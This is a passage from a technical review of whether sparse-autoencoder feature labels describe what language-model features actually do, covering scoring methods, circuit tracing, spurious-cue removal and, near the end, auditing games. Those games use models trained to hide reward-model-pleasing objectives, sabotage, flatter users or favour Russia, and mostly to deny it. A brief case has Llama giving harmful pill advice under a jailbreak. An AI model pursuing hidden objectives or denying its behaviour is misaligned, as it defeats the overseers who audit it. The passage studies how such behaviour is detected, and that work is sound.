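| All three kinds of evidence in one prompt | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
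| All three labels joined together | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

Activating texts gave better labels than either effect-based method on the input test in every case. The paper's tables cover seven combinations of model and feature type, including three in an appendix. On the output test, token change beat activating texts in six of the seven, by at most 6.9 points, and vocabulary projection beat them in only four. This contradicts the paper's statement that the effect-based methods won as consistently on the output test as activating texts did on the input test. For Llama's residual SAEs, labels based on activating texts passed the output test 72% of the time, so such labels can describe effects fairly well.

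When the explainer was given all three kinds of evidence at once, its labels beat those from activating texts alone on both tests in six of the seven cases, though some margins were small. Joining the three finished labels worked even better on most of the output tests, perhaps partly because the judge then had more description to match against the texts.

The one-in-three chance rate makes the output figures look better than they are. If the judge always recognises a label that fits and guesses otherwise, a pass rate of $P$ means that a share

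$$k=\frac{P-\tfrac13}{1-\tfrac13}=\frac{3P-1}{2}$$

of the labels fit. For Gemma's residual SAEs, $k$ is 24% with activating texts and 50% with all three labels joined. For the MLP SAEs it rises from 3% to 25%. Better evidence helps a lot here, but at least half of the labels still don't identify the feature's effect.

Six graduate students also rated labels for 100 Gemma features, and their ratings broadly agreed with the automated tests. Labels made from activating texts were rated higher on inputs than labels made from projection, which were rated higher on effects. Labels made from the combination were rated highest on both. Projection's advantage on effects was smaller than in the automated test.

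The output test pools texts from strengthening and weakening the feature, and it doesn't distinguish concepts that the feature promotes from concepts that it suppresses. A label could therefore pass because its concept appears when the feature is weakened, and someone who used that label for steering would steer the wrong way.

### Raising the activation score

The second row of the table has the study's most direct evidence on whether labels with higher explanation scores describe a feature's effects better. Transluce, a research organisation, wrote several labels for each Llama neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. These labels passed the input test 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for ordinary labels, and the output test 39.0% of the time, compared with 36.9%.

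Each output figure has a 95% interval of ±1.9 points, so the gap of 2.1 points is about 1.5 standard errors if the two are treated as independent. Even if the gap is real, $k$ rises only from 5% to 9%. Vocabulary projection reached 19% on the same neurons, although its labels did much worse on the input test. Selecting by simulation score therefore clearly improved descriptions of what activates a neuron, but improved descriptions of what the neuron does only slightly, if at all.

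The two sets of labels also came from different explainers. According to *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), Transluce trained its explainer on labels with high simulation scores, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for the ordinary labels. The comparison therefore tests a whole process built around the score, rather than the score alone. Steering with a single neuron may also change the text too little for any label to pass.

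### Several scores for one label

FADE gives each label four separate scores, three of them about activity.

*Clarity* measures whether someone could use the label to write texts that activate the feature. A model writes such texts, and the score compares them with random natural texts. *Responsiveness* uses only natural texts, which a model sorts by whether they contain the concept. Both scores equal |2 × AUC − 1|, which is essentially SAEScientist-Bench's separation score on a scale from 0 to 1.

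*Purity* uses the same natural texts but measures how far the strongest activity is confined to the concept. It is the average precision,

$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of texts above the $j$-th activity threshold that contain the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all texts with the concept that lie above it.

The fourth score, *faithfulness*, concerns effects. Puri and colleagues steer with the feature at several strengths, and a model judges what share $R$ of the continuations contain the concept. With $R_0$ for the share when the feature is set to zero,

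$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{\max(\max R-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

If the concept appears in 5% of texts when the feature is set to zero and in 24% at the best strength, faithfulness is (0.24 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) = 0.2.

Scoring a label on separate measures can show what is wrong with it. One feature is active on the idiom "under one's belt", but its label is just "belt". The label scores high on responsiveness and purity because the natural texts that activate the feature do mention belts. It scores low on clarity because a model given the label "belt" writes about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature.

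Puri and colleagues compared several sets of labels for an SAE with 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B.

| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's, from activating texts | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Puri and colleagues' own, from activating texts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| From the tokens the feature promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

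Their own labels scored higher than Neuronpedia's on all three activity measures but no higher on faithfulness. Improving the explainer's prompt also raised activity scores but not faithfulness. Going from no worked examples to twenty raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, while faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. Showing the explainer 50 activating texts instead of five also raised the activity scores and left faithfulness at 0.17.

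These results complement the Transluce comparison because they concern SAE features, for which steering has a visible effect and faithfulness can improve. In both studies, labels rewritten to fit activity better described effects little or no better. Basing labels on promoted tokens did improve their fit to effects, but made them somewhat less clear.

A high simulation score did not even guarantee high scores on the other measures of activity. In a sample of Llama neurons that Transluce had labelled, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the rest, and lower purity.

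Faithfulness doesn't measure whether the steered text stays coherent, and a correct label for a feature that suppresses a concept doesn't raise the score. The strength of the intervention also isn't held fixed. In one comparison, neurons in Gemma 2 2B had higher clarity than SAE features (0.67 against 0.57) but lower faithfulness (0.01 against 0.16). The researchers steered with a neuron by multiplying its current activity, which may be close to zero, but for SAE features they used multiples of the highest activity they had recorded. The neurons' low faithfulness may therefore partly reflect weaker interventions.

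### How the two kinds of label differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues read two labels for each of 100 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, one based on activating texts and the other on vocabulary projection, and sorted the pairs into four groups.

| Relation | Share | Label from activating texts | Label from projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and fantasy | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and suspense |
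| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different | 13% | Notable places, organisations or events | Self-reflection and purpose |

In the "composition" group, each label describes part of what the feature does. The paper's main example is a feature that activates on writing about business competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who had only the label based on activating texts might use the feature to steer towards business news and get text about battles instead. In the "abstraction" group, the promoted tokens express a broader concept than the activating texts, so the label based on those texts would be a reasonable guide to the topic of the steered text.

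These shares cover only labels that passed both tests. A label based on activating texts can pass the output test only by fitting the feature's effects or by chance, so the two kinds of label probably agree less often among features in general.

*From Input to Output* used a stricter standard and found less agreement between features' inputs and outputs. Its agent wrote one statement about input and one about output for each of 250 features of Gemma 2 2B. For 215 features, both statements passed their tests. The two statements expressed the same core concept for 29% of these 215 features and different but related concepts for 64%. For the other 7%, the researchers could not establish a connection. One feature in the related group is active on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. A feature with no established connection is active on the word "progress" and promotes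 British forms such as "whilst".

The two studies use different standards for when a label is good enough, and the right standard depends on how the label will be used. The tourism label is good enough for someone who wants the model to bring up travel, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which words the feature makes more likely.

### Choosing features with effect-based labels

The same agent provides a test of whether descriptions of a feature's effects help with a task. The agent steers with a feature in texts that activate the feature, writes a description of the output, and revises it for up to ten rounds. The output score is the share of the total rise in token scores that the description covers, minus a penalty for tokens that the description covers but the feature suppresses. Suppose a feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and an unrelated token by 1, and lowers "fierce"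 by 1. The description "affectionate words" scores 5/6, or 0.83. A broader description that also covers "fierce" scores 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67.

The agent's statements averaged 66.7% on this score, compared with 27.8% for labels made by token change. The comparison favours the agent because it receives its score after each round and can revise its statements. The agent also uses about 758,000 tokens of model text per feature, while token change uses fewer than 5,000.

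The researchers then took 500 AxBench concepts, each paired with a feature of Gemma 2 2B. A model used the agent's statements and scores to judge which features would steer well. The researchers kept different fractions of the pairs and averaged the steering scores across those fractions. The average was 23% higher than without selection, and 30.5% higher than with selection by Arad and colleagues' output score. These figures imply that selecting by output score did about 6% worse than no selection. The output score had helped on the larger Gemma 2 9B, so its value seems to depend on the model or the set-up.

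This comes close to measuring usefulness, because the steered texts were the same under every method and only the choice of features varied. But the judge also saw the agent's scores, so the comparison does not isolate the labels. The 23% gain is also small in absolute terms, raising the average steering score from 0.14 for the unselected features to about 0.17, out of a possible 2.

### Effects that depend on strength and on other features

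A label based on effects usually describes one feature at a single steering strength or a few strengths pooled together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether such descriptions hold under other conditions. They varied the strength over a wide range, steered with several features together, and compared the results with steering in random directions.

The "AI self-disclaimer" features already discussed show how much steering strength matters. Two labellers who saw the Qwen model's contemplative texts without knowing their origin described them as "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". Nobody had suggested this description from the unsteered texts. But only 12 of the 96 steered answers were free of heavy repetition. The related feature in Gemma 2 2B gives clearer evidence, because all of the steered answers used the collective "we" voice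 and 89% of them passed the same repetition check.

If interventions were scored at one fixed strength, a label would therefore score well if it described the voice that appears at that strength. An accurate label would have to give the range of strengths over which it holds. Finding that range also requires a good check for broken text, because the usual detectors look only for loops and very short answers. In some of the Qwen experiments, these detectors flagged no broken text even though the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal.

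Single-feature labels can also miss what features do together. Three features in the Qwen model have labels about philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers, and wonder at the cosmos. When the researchers weakened any one of them by a fixed amount, the model still wrote normal recipes and instructions for changing a tyre. When they weakened all three by that amount, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but had meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of the content. Nothing in the three labels would lead a reader to expect this effect on recipes.

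Weakening three features at once is a bigger intervention than weakening one, so the researchers also compared interventions that distorted the model's activity by about the same amount.

| Intervention in Qwen3-1.7B | Answers with meaningless codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone, weakened twice as much | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
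| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

The other sets of three often damaged the text too, but not in this way, so the codes seem specific to the original three. The contrast with the single feature is based on only a few answers, and the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. In Llama 3.1 8B, weakening three features together broke 20.8% of answers to ordinary tasks, while weakening one of them enough to cause similar distortion broke 12.5%, and those intervals overlap heavily. Some of the joint effect therefore comes from the intervention being larger.

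## Reading circuits and removing unwanted cues

Features also act together when nobody is steering the model. Researchers trace circuits, the sets of connected features behind a behaviour, to find out how a model reached an answer. An algorithm first finds the features that contributed to the answer, then a person or another model reads their labels to work out what each feature was doing.

### How labels enter circuit analysis

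Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". They used single neurons as features. For each neuron, they multiplied its activity $v$ on the prompt by the rate at which the output changes with that activity:

$$A(v)=v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

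Here $m$ is the sum of the model's scores for the five most likely next tokens, and the gradient comes from a copy of the model that replaces nonlinear steps with linear ones. A neuron stays in the circuit if $A(v)$ is at least 0.5% of $m$. If $m$ is 100, a neuron with an activity of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 contributes 0.6 and stays, while one with the same activity and a gradient of 0.2 contributes 0.4 and is removed. The formula doesn't use labels, so a wrong label leaves the graph unchanged but makes explanations of it wrong.

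For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups they named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups suggest that the model first links Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin.

Readers can fit some of the labels to this story only because they know the question. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. A neuron in the "say Austin" group has a label about words ending in "un". Someone who took the Houston label literally might conclude that the model confuses Dallas with Houston.

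To test this explanation, the researchers strengthened or weakened each group. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the groups' names. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer.

The labels came from Transluce, whose labels usually failed Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test of effects, but they seem to have been a reasonable guide here. The algorithm had already shown that the neurons contributed to the answer, and the question narrowed down what they might be doing. It is harder to tell how much the labels added, because random groups from the same 257 neurons might also have changed the answer, and the explanation of the circuit leaves out 234 of them.

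### Grouping features by label or by effect

Annotating one such graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses GPT-5 mini instead. The model labels each feature from five activating texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then groups the features based on those labels. This costs about five cents for a small graph of 40 to 80 features.

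They tried it on 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas, using features of Gemma 2 2B. In 97 cases, one of the groups matched the intermediate step, such as Texas. In two of the other three, the model missed relevant features that were in the graph, and in the third the graph contained none. Suppressing the matching groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activity raised it.

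The labels were good enough for this task, but the task is easy. The grouping model is given the question and the most likely answers, so it can guess that there should be a Texas group. On arithmetic questions, the labels were too coarse to reveal the structure that earlier research had found. A label such as "numbers" could predict a feature's activity very well, yet a reader could not learn from it whether the feature handles the last digit or the rough size of the sum.

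Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs, using two tests modelled on detection. In the first, a model reads a description of a group and picks its member from ten feature labels. It was right 80.8% of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human-made ones, and 66.6% for the human-made groups. This test favours the automatic groups, because a model formed them by comparing labels, as the test does. In the second, a model picks out the texts that activate the group's features. The two kinds of group did about equally well (81.7% and 81.8%).

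The researchers also used labels to look for circuits worth studying. They annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia snippets, had another model rate how interesting each was, and read the top ten. Only two were interesting, but the researchers did not have to read the other 990. In one of the two, the model being studied was continuing a sentence about a highway that follows "the North", and features about rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead.

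A second paper by the Transluce group, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, groups neurons by what they do and labels the groups afterwards. For every pair of neurons, the method computes two similarities. The first, $a$, compares how much each token of the prompt contributes to the neurons' activity, and the second, $b$, compares how much the neurons contribute to each candidate next token. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two as

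$$s=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

If two neurons respond to the same words ($a=0.9$) but promote different answers ($b=0.1$), $s$ is only 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a plain average, so they will probably end up in different groups.

Each group gets two descriptions, one of its inputs and one of its outputs, and each description gets a simulation score. On eight hand-made groups for the Dallas question, an expert's descriptions averaged 0.78 for inputs and 0.65 for outputs, while a model's averaged 0.77 and 0.81. The model had an advantage because the researchers kept the best-scoring of its 20 attempts.

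The "state" group had the highest input scores, at 0.93 for the expert and 0.98 for the model. In the earlier steering test, it was the only group that did not change the top answer. This is a single case, and a group can contribute to an answer without changing which answer ranks first, but the group with the best-scoring input description did not have the strongest effect.

*ADAG* also includes a more practical test on a known jailbreak, in which a user in a hurry asks Llama 3.1 8B Instruct about five leftover pills and the model sometimes recommends taking them all at once. The researchers sorted the neurons involved into 20 groups, steered the model with each group, and used a judge model to evaluate 50 answers per setting. Without steering, 28% of the answers contained harmful advice.

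| Label of the group | Harmful answers with the group set to zero | Harmful answers with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first label is a good guide, since switching off a "safety redirect" should make harmful advice more common. The last two labels suggest the opposite of what happened. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. The standard errors are at most about seven points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Someone who relied on the labels and suppressed the group that sounded most dangerous would therefore have increased harmful answers.

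These labels summarise the groups' outputs as well as their inputs, but the output descriptions cover only the first token of the answer. Whether advice is harmful depends on the whole answer.

### Features that direct attention

Some features in a circuit may have no effect that a description of tokens would capture. In an attention layer, each position in the text draws information from earlier positions. It does so by comparing its own vector, called a query, with a vector at each earlier position, called a key. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated from the weights alone how each SAE feature changes these vectors in the next layer. If feature $i$ is active at the position doing the looking and feature $j$ at an earlier position, their contribution to the match between the two is

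$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the features' contributions to the query and the key, and $d$ is the length of those vectors. The researchers flagged features that concentrate attention on a few others or strongly attract it. They then switched off each flagged feature on the text where it was most active, and did the same with an unflagged feature of similar size at the same position. The flagged features' effects on attention were typically at least 43 times as large for queries and 9 times as large for keys.

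A label that describes the texts that activate such a feature does not describe this role. In the two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features promoted a clear cluster of related tokens, although that share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose. In most layers, the remaining features played a larger part in attention. Many of these may still have accurate labels for the texts that activate them, and the study did not compare attention roles with explanation scores. But its results suggest that keeping only the features with meaningful labels, as in the Dallas circuit, could leave out the ones that move information between positions in the text.

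### A label that fits the feature but not the story

*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes its features from the matrix that turns a model's activity into next-token scores. The method breaks a logit-lens score into contributions from these features, and a model labels each feature by describing the tokens most closely associated with it.

One author audited 99 labels from the paper's figures, checking whether each label described the feature's tokens and whether the feature's contribution supported the interpretation given in the figure. The author rated 85 labels as readable, while the other 14 belonged to features for things like capital letters and spacing. Only 66 of the readable labels also supported the interpretation. The other 19, or 22% of the readable labels, would have given a reader the wrong idea or no useful one.

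For example, in the prompt "After reviewing the evidence, the jury found the defendant", a feature whose top tokens are "happy" and "happily" slightly raises the score for "guilty". A reader could easily infer from the label "happy" that the model expects the jury to be pleased with the verdict. A better description of the tokens would not have helped, because the label is already accurate. The researchers concluded that the feature gives little information about the legal sense of "guilty" and did not count it as support.

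The 22% is only a rough guide, since the labels came from figures that the researchers had chosen to show. To check readability, they also had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the features from their tokens alone, and it agreed with the author on 81.8% of the labels. The model was not given the interpretations or the contributions, so only one person judged whether the labels supported the story.

### Scoring explanations against published ones

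A common alternative is to compare an explanation with one that experts have already published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain six circuits that people had analysed. The circuits consist mostly of attention heads, the separate units inside an attention layer. GPT-2 small uses the best-known one to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

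The agent received the list of components and had to explain each one. It ran about 14 experiments per component, in which it could read attention patterns, apply the logit lens and swap in activity from other prompts. It then grouped the components by function. A judge model, GPT-5, matched each explanation to one of the published ones. The agent did fairly well but rarely agreed fully with the experts. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass did about as well.

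These scores were hard to interpret, partly because some of the published explanations were doubtful. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly rejected the description would lose marks. Comparing final answers also gives no credit for good experiments, which may be why the agent scored no better than the one-pass system.

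The third problem is that the models had already memorized the circuit. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit, it listed specific heads and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized it. To test whether the agent was relying on memorized information, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy barely changed until scrambled results made up about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. The agent therefore used the evidence, but accuracy could have held steady up to that point either because of memorization or because a real pattern was still visible through the noise.

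The researchers propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They use the size of the change as the distance between the heads. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

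With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.3$, the score is 0.33. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows averages for five of the six circuits.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
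| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The experts' groups did best in every row, so the human analyses capture real structure despite their flaws. But the swap test checks only which components belong together. Exchanging the names of two groups would make the explanation wrong without changing any score.

### Removing a cue with SHIFT

People who use labels to repair a model can judge the labels by whether the repair works. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for repairing classifiers that have learned a spurious cue, one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not a legitimate reason for it. The paper's classifier predicts a person's profession from a short biography, and the spurious cue is gender.

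1. Train the classifier on biographies in which profession and gender always go together, such as male professors and female nurses. Either one is then enough to get every answer right.
2. Trace the circuit to find the SAE features that contribute most to the classifier's output.
3. Have a person read each feature, using the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to profession.
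4. Ablate the features judged irrelevant.
5. Measure accuracy on balanced biographies, in which gender says nothing about profession.

The first four steps use the person's judgement in place of biographies of female professors or male nurses, which most other remedies would require.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) reports results for SHIFT with a general-purpose SAE. On balanced biographies, the repaired classifier got 88.5% of professions right, and its output matched the person's gender 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Its lowest accuracy for any combination of profession and gender was 76.0%. With an SAE specialised for the subject, overall accuracy was 90.2%, the gender match was 53.4%, and the lowest accuracy for any combination was 88.5%. These early results mainly show that the approach can work.

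The improvement with the specialised SAE provides little evidence about labels. Muhamed and colleagues replaced the human judgement with a search over the 1 to 200 features that most affected how well the classifier tracked gender on balanced data. SHIFT was meant to work without such data. The specialised SAE also had relevant features that the general one lacked, and rewording the labels could not have added them.

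In SHIFT, a label only has to lead the judge to the right decision about whether to remove a feature. Suppose a feature is active on "she" and "her". The label "something about women" is vague and might get a mediocre detection score, but it is enough to get the feature removed. "Third-person pronouns" could score much better, yet a judge who read only that label might keep the feature.

### Two labelling agents and a chest X-ray classifier

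Later versions of this approach use a model as the judge, and SAEBench includes an automated test based on SHIFT. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives two judges different instructions. Its classifier is meant to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on the image, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. To make this problem as bad as possible, the researchers trained the classifier on 576 images with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither.

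They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on an image model and kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes. Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled each feature and scored it from 0 to 10, in two versions. The "tube agent" scored how clearly the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and the "spurious agent" scored how far it marked something other than evidence of a collapsed lung. Neither agent was told which images contained drains. The tube agent gave 24 features a score of at least 8, and the spurious agent gave 38 features a score that high.

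Both agents selected feature 216. The tube agent's label was "Oblique linear course of a chest drain / catheter tube crossing the lung field", and the spurious agent's was "oblique chest drain / thoracostomy tube coursing across the hemithorax". The spurious agent also picked features for heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and black borders.

Unlike in SHIFT, the researchers did not ablate the selected features. They used the features' activity to sort 600 further images into those that probably showed the cue and those that probably did not, and took the average difference in the image model's activity as a direction $v$. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on that direction. For a classifier with the score $w\cdot z+b$, where $z$ is the activity, one version of the penalty is

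$$\lambda\,(w\cdot v)^2$$

This is zero when moving an image's activity along $v$ leaves the score unchanged. Penalising several directions at once gave the best results, perhaps because drains vary in side and position.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the confounded images | 33.3% |
| Training on balanced images | 56.0% |
| Penalty based on either agent's features | Around 56%, and higher in several versions |

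The two agents' features worked about equally well. Each set of eight directions contained almost all of the direction that the researchers had computed from true drain labels (0.982 and 0.983, where 1 is complete). Eight random directions would typically reach about 0.1.

The test set has only 25 patients in each combination of disease and drain, so one patient shifts a group's score by four percentage points in a single run. That is too few patients to safely conclude that the agents' features beat balanced training. The process also made some use of drain labels, since the researchers balanced the 600 images by drain status and tuned their settings on a validation set grouped the same way.

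The repairs were nearly the same even though the instructions, the wordings and some of the features differed, but many of the selected labels named the drain. If feature 216 had instead been labelled "thin bright diagonal line", that label might have predicted its activity just as well, but the tube agent would have had little reason to select it. For this task, whether a label mentions the cue may therefore matter more than how well it scores.

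The study doesn't prove this, because Fel and colleagues varied the instructions, not the accuracy of the labels. A direct test would give the same 120 features labels with higher and lower scores, then compare the repaired classifiers. Label accuracy must matter at some point. A collapsed lung often shows up as a thin line where the edge of the lung has pulled away from the chest wall. If an agent labeled a feature that detects this line as a catheter feature, the penalty would discourage the classifier from using real evidence of the disease.

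### A useful direction with unhelpful labels

In one case from the same paper, selecting by label would have failed. The language model OLMo 3 7B became more sycophantic during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, meaning it changed its answer more often when a user objected. Fel and colleagues computed a direction for sycophancy from the model's activity before that training. When they penalised reliance on this direction during training, sycophancy stayed near its earlier level and the model kept most of its benchmark gains.

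They also had Claude Sonnet 5 label the direction at every layer from the training tokens that activated it most, without telling the model where the direction came from. The labels mentioned agreement or taking a stance only in the first eight layers. In later layers, they described formatting, stock phrases and the boundaries between passages. Anyone who searched these labels for "sycophancy" would have discarded most of a direction that worked.

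The labels may have described the activating tokens correctly. A judge model found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training answers, so the data contained few examples that a label could describe. The researchers could find the direction because they already knew which behaviour they wanted to prevent and could collect examples of it.

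## Auditing models for hidden behaviour

Fel and colleagues knew they were looking for sycophancy, but an auditor usually doesn't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. Feature labels seem well suited to this problem because a dictionary covers thousands of concepts that nobody had to choose in advance, and an auditor can scan the labels of the active features for anything odd. Researchers have tested how well this works on models in which they had planted a behaviour.

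### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The first group knows the answer, so it can score the investigators, which is impossible in an audit of an ordinary model. Investigators may have to describe the behaviour, or pick out the affected models from several, in which case false alarms also count against them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. A person working with an automated agent sorted all five correctly, but the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they did. The models in the games below mostly deny their behaviour or give no sign of it.

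An investigator with labelled features typically works in three steps:

1. Run the model on some prompts and record which features are most active at each token.
2. Read those features' labels and guess what the model might be doing.
3. Test the guess, usually by talking to the model.

The last step catches many bad guesses, so a wrong label is more likely to waste time than to produce a false finding. But if no label prompts the right guess, the investigator has nothing to test.

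### The hidden-objective game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set such a game for four teams of researchers. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. It had learned from invented documents describing 52 biases that a supposed Oxford study had found in all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The target acted on 47 of them. To win, the teams had to work out the objective behind these odd habits, not just find a few of them.

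*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites the game among studies in which SAEs helped reveal undesired traits. However, the teams had more than the labels to work with. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier successes on this target depended crucially on access to the target model's training data.

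People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent that could chat with the target, search its training data by meaning and inspect its features. In one example, the agent used interpretability tools to guess that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning it. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Agents tended to stick to their first ideas. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

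Bricken and colleagues describe interpretability tools and the data search as key to winning. But the SAE's benefit depended on its training data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. The successful SAE may therefore have worked partly as an indirect way to search those documents.

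Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later ran new agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same target. The researchers trained the SAE only on general data, at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Access to this SAE did not reliably raise the agents' success rate under any combination of tools. The SAE had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have biases. Even if a label predicted the chocolate feature's activity perfectly, an agent would learn about only one of the target's odd habits from it.

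The same agents did better with a natural language autoencoder, which writes a free-text description of all the activity at a token instead of listing features from a fixed dictionary. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and then read a description that included the phrase "known reward model biases". The agents had such successes even when they could not search the training data. However, the comparison with the SAE slightly favoured the autoencoder, because it started as a copy of the target, which had already learned from the invented documents, while the SAE had to learn its features from general text.

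### AuditBench

Results from a single target are weak evidence about labels in general, because the target's dictionary may lack the feature that matters. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many targets. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation. Others appear only in particular situations, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. Four of the models have each behaviour, two trained on documents describing it and two on example conversations. Within each pair, one model is less likely than the other to confess to the behaviour.

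The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target and write the target's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each setting adds one more tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, the agent submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if a judge model marks any of them as capturing the planted behaviour. The agent makes 16 attempts on each target, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

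| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, with many varied prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's answer, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
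| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they use only the target's text. Tools that read or change the target's internal activity did less well. On targets trained on documents that resisted confession less strongly, the five internal tools averaged 46.9% success, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On less resistant targets trained on conversations, the tools made almost no difference, and on the more resistant targets they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. Most of the internal tools' gains came from one kind of steering and from activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activity.

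Labels could do little to improve detection of some behaviours. Chat alone was enough to identify flattery reliably, and the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts without any added tool. The overall rate therefore understates how much a tool can help with behaviours that rarely show up in ordinary conversation.

### How the labels reach the agent

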